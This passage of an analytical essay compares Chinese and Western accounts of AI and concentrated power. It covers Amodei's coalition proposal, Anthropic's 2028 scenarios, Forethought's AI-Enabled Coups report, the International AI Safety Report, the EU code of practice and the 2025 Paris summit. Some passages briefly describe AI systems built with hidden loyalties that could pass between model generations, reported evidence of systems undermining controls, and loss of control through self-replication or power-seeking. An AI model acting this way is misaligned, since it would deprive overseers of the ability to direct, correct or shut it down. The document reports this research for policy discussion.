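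Amodei's later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes how the owner of such a country, if it had 100 million geniuses, could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone production, weapons design and intelligence. A state opposing it with AI three years older might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

He also fears what governments could do at home. A dictator needs soldiers, police and informers, and some of them refuse to carry out the worst orders. AI surveillance of everyone and autonomous weapons would remove this limit, so repression could become "potentially permanent". In the January essay he ranked those who might abuse AI in this way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, summarises the order as the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then other autocracies, and finally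 AI companies. Amodei thinks the Chinese people would be most likely to suffer.

Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would also defend one another, coordinate safety rules and spread the economic benefits. Chinese diplomats accuse America of forming closed circles, and Amodei openly wants to make it "less and less attractive" to stay outside the coalition. But he also wants it to grow, ideally to include the whole world. Each member would keep authority over its own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression. This condition is almost the reverse of China's equality clause, under which a country's social system must not affect its right to AI.

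Amodei would restrict democracies' own use of AI far more than the Action Plan does. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He would ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic policing and allow a court or legal panel to switch off military ones. He would also stop agencies from buying bulk personal data that they could not otherwise collect, and would give anyone facing legal action by the government access to AI as capable as the government's. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* contrasts these principles with Anthropic's own defence work and its ties to Palantir, which sells data analysis to security agencies.

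Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents the argument as two scenarios. The company released it on 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing. In the good scenario, Washington tightens its chip controls and democracies lead by 12 to 24 months. In the bad one, Chinese laboratories catch up or overtake, and authoritarian governments shape the rules. Anthropic argues that a close race is also bad for safety, because companies would rush out models and governments would hesitate to regulate. It thinks a large American lead would leave time for caution and make safety talks with China more productive.

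A lead provides time for caution, but the leader may not use it. American laboratories also compete with each other, and keeping China two years behind would not slow that race. Three months before the paper came out, Anthropic itself had dropped its promise to pause development. The company also has a commercial interest in controls that weaken its Chinese competitors. That interest is a reason to want better evidence that a leader would slow down, though it does not refute the company's argument.

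### A coup by a small group

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the British research organisation Forethought, starts from the same observation about refusal as Amodei but applies it to every country. Someone who seizes power today needs officers to pass on orders, soldiers to obey them, and officials to keep the country running. A leader who could replace these people with AI would no longer need their consent.

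The researchers describe several ways this could happen, even in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to him personally. An executive at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later buys. Developers already use AI to build new models, so a hidden loyalty might pass from one generation to the next without anyone noticing. A few people could also keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, break into computer networks or design weapons.

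They want AI in government and the armed forces to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. They also want outside experts to inspect models for hidden loyalties, governments to buy from more than one supplier, and no small group to have sole access to the strongest systems. This last demand is hard to reconcile with wanting America to hold a commanding lead, because such a lead tends to give a very small group control of the best models.

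*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power is not by itself a catastrophe, and that anyone who claims it is must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Davidson and his colleagues give a good answer in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is that correction depends on people who can refuse, and AI could make those people unnecessary. Chinese texts explain that a country with a technical lead can harm others by cutting off supplies or demanding concessions, but they rarely explain why the victims could not recover. China's own advances since Washington restricted its access to chips suggest that a large country can partly recover, though a small one might not.

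Nobody has carried out such a coup, which would require AI that can do most of the work of an army or a civil service. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a more ordinary route to concentrated power. One anonymous respondent imagined the three largest AI companies gathering huge amounts of data and selling it to a government that used it for surveillance. This would not require a coup, and each step might be legal.

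### Lists of misuse and malfunction

Western governments and scientists also list AI risks without blaming any country. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" effects. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from invented facts to loss of control, which the report defines as AI operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The report covers systemic effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

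Using evidence from before December 2025, the report found that AI systems could not yet escape control in this way but were improving in relevant abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reached a similar view in August but cited growing evidence that systems sometimes use their limited ability to undermine controls. It also noted that people could deliberately cause a loss of control by releasing an AI system designed to act by itself.

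The Safety Report is only partly a Western text. China nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, and the contributors include two professors at Tsinghua University and a researcher from Concordia AI in Beijing. The United States supported the first edition but declined to support this one.

The report has no section on the main concern of either Chinese diplomats or Forethought. It has none on seizures of power, although Davidson and Hadshar both belonged to the writing group. The 2025 edition had sections on market concentration and on the gap in AI research between countries, but the 2026 edition dropped both after narrowing its scope to risks from the most advanced AI. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, partly made up for this in a foreword calling for fair access to computing power and data, which is much closer to China's position than anything in the report's list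 of risks.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI works in a similar way, but has more legal consequence. Independent experts drafted the code. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the work on safety describe it as a voluntary way for companies to meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, developers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks:

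- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

If they find a risk unacceptable, they must reduce it and reassess the model until the risk is acceptable. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), they will often have to use the best methods available, unless a weaker method can conclusively rule out the risk.

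Companies must also look for other dangers, including those to fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives harm to democratic processes as one example. A developer could therefore have to consider whether its model helps someone undermine an election, but the code does not require it to consider which country leads in AI or whether others have equal access to it.

### The accounts side by side

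The table compares the four Western positions with the main Chinese texts.

| | Who is the threat? | What would people or states lose? | Permanently? | Who gets protection? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese texts | A state that uses its lead against others; also AI itself | Equal chances to develop, sovereignty, human control | Seldom discussed | Mainly states | Equal rights, shared technology, UN and WAICO |
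| US strategy | China and other adversaries | Economic and military advantage, control of standards | Not claimed | America and its allies | An American lead, exports to partners, controls on rivals |
| Amodei | The Chinese Communist Party above all; also democracies and companies | Personal freedom, the security of democracies | Possibly | Persons and democratic states | A democratic lead, with limits on its use |
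| *AI-Enabled Coups* | Leaders, officers or executives in any country | Checks on power | Possibly | Citizens | Shared access, inspections, AI that obeys the law |
| Safety Report and EU code | Criminals, hostile states, careless developers, AI itself | Lives, security, rights, human control | For loss of control, no clear way back | Mainly persons | Testing, safeguards, preparation for failures |

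The Chinese row combines texts with different purposes. TC260's safety frameworks, for example, would fit better in the last row. American policy is also less uniform than the table suggests, since California and several other states have passed AI safety laws that the administration considers burdensome.

### Is an American lead the safeguard or the danger?

In Anthropic's good scenario, America has a two-year lead in 2028 and democracies set the rules, and Anthropic expects AI to develop more safely as a result. In the same scenario, Chinese officials would see one country controlling the best chips and models and deciding who else could have them. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It takes this as evidence that the controls work, but Beijing could cite it as evidence of a monopoly.

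Chinese and Western accounts disagree about what the country leading in AI would do with its power. Amodei trusts democracies more because elections, courts and a free press restrain their governments. This is a good reason for an American to prefer an American lead, but a weaker one for a Brazilian, who cannot vote in American elections and would struggle to challenge a chip rule in an American court. The wars and coups listed in China's 2023 report on American hegemony were the work of an elected government. Mowshowitz, who agrees with Amodei about denying chips to China, writes that the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others.

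Amodei's answer is a coalition that outsiders would have a way to join and whose members would keep their sovereignty. Current American policy is less generous. Even some Pax Silica members remain subject to chip controls, and the Action Plan threatens tariffs against allies that sell to buyers Washington opposes. The coalition might still persuade countries that a democratic lead was safe for them, but they would have to trust Washington to adopt terms it has not offered so far.

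China's remedy has an equally serious weakness. Its diplomats call for all states to have the same right to AI but do not address how a government would use it on its own people. If Amodei is right that AI could make a dictatorship permanent, equal rights would spread that danger to every country with a dictator. Equal rights would also not produce equal power. America and China would still have most of the chips and researchers, so smaller countries might just face two dominant powers instead of one.

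Whether the chip controls make anyone safer also depends on how much they delay China. They might end the close race that Anthropic considers so dangerous if they created a wide and lasting lead. But if they delay China by only several months, the race stays close and both sides have less reason to trust each other.

### Do Chinese texts ignore power inside a country?

Chinese texts on AI governance discuss equality between states far more than limits on power within them. The 2023 Initiative's sovereignty clause, for example, protects governments but not their citizens. Amodei and Forethought would both consider protection missing where it is most needed, because the people best placed to use AI for repression or a coup are often already in charge.

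Beijing is also concerned about concentrated corporate power at home. Premier Li Qiang's 2025 warning about an "exclusive game" covered companies as well as countries. Chinese regulators had already stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, in 2020 and fined Alibaba about 18 billion yuan in 2021 for abusing its market position. But such measures transfer power from companies to the state, and Chinese officials do not discuss the danger that the state could become too strong for anyone to restrain.

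The American government also says little about this danger. The Action Plan promises to respect civil liberties when the government collects scientific data, but proposes none of Amodei's limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons. It also says federal agencies should buy language models only from developers that keep them "free from top-down ideological bias", which means officials must decide what counts as bias. This power is much narrower than China's control over public chatbots, because it concerns only what the government buys. The European Union goes further in limiting governments. Its AI Act bans social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition, but exempts military and national security uses.

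The sharper contrast is between governments and independent writers. Officials of every country tend to locate the worst danger outside their own government, but American writers can contradict their officials more freely than Chinese writers can. Davidson and his colleagues could publish a study of how an elected president might use AI to seize power, and Amodei could rank democracies second on his list of threats. A Chinese study of how a party leader might seize power with AI would be very hard to publish. The absence of this risk from Chinese texts is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese researchers think about it.

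### Where the accounts agree

The EU code and China's technical guidance describe loss of control in very similar terms. The code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes. The Chinese standards committee TC260 had warned about both in 2024. The main difference is that developers in Europe have a legal duty to assess the risk, whereas China has no binding test for it.

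Chinese and Western texts also agree that AI should not help terrorists and criminals with weapons or cyberattacks. They agree less about open models. Bengio and his colleagues warn that users can remove the safeguards from these models, but the Chinese and American governments both encourage open models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a dilemma in which spreading AI widely makes it harder to monitor, while keeping it in few hands creates unaccountable power.

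The EU code and China's Initiative both address manipulation, but the similarity is mostly in the wording. The EU code covers AI that distorts what large numbers of people believe or do, whereas the Initiative treats manipulation as interference in other states. A government's campaign to manipulate its own citizens would therefore be a problem only under the EU code.

Europeans share some of Beijing's worries about depending on American technology. In a 2024 report for the European Commission, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi found that the EU relied on other countries for more than 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. The AI Diffusion Rule would also have left most EU members out of the group of countries with nearly unrestricted access to chips. The Commission and China's commerce ministry both objected on the day the rule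 was announced. The Commission said Washington should see the EU as an economic opportunity, not a security risk.

The similarity has limits. The Commission wanted better treatment as an ally and did not call the controls hegemonic. The Netherlands helps enforce the embargo on chipmaking equipment for China, and several European countries have restricted Huawei in their mobile networks. In Europe, "technological sovereignty" usually means having domestic suppliers and the freedom to apply European law. It is more about reducing dependence than shielding a government from criticism. But European and Chinese officials could both use the phrase to argue for buying fewer American services.

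### Who signed in Paris, and who refused

US allies split over the statement from the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. France hosted the summit with India as co-chair, and about 60 countries and organisations endorsed its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. They included China, Germany, India, Japan, Canada, Australia, the European Commission and the African Union. The United States and Britain refused to sign.

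The signatories wanted to narrow digital divides, help developing countries build AI capacity and encourage innovation while "avoiding market concentration". Beijing had been asking for the first two since 2023. The language on market concentration resembles its objection to monopolies, though the signatories were referring to markets and did not accuse any state. In return, China endorsed an approach to AI that was "human rights based", a phrase that does not appear in its own Initiative. This committed China to little, since the statement is not binding and includes no way to check how governments behave.

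The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry and that America intended to remain the leader in AI. He warned other countries that working with authoritarian governments would chain them to a master who wanted to seize their information infrastructure. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. It could therefore have signed a text with stronger language on security, but that would not have met Vance's objection to regulation.

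Amodei did not defend the statement either. He called the summit a missed opportunity because it had paid too little attention to AI's security risks and the speed of its progress. He also repeated that democracies must lead. He agreed with Washington on who should lead but wanted more regulation than it would accept. France and China could agree on sharing AI more widely, even though their governments differ greatly in how far citizens can challenge them.

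The United States and China moved further apart in 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes about six weeks in which the G7 leaders met AI executives at Évian in France, all UN members met in Geneva, and China prepared to host its own conference in Shanghai. European governments took part in the first two meetings, and a few joined WAICO in Shanghai.
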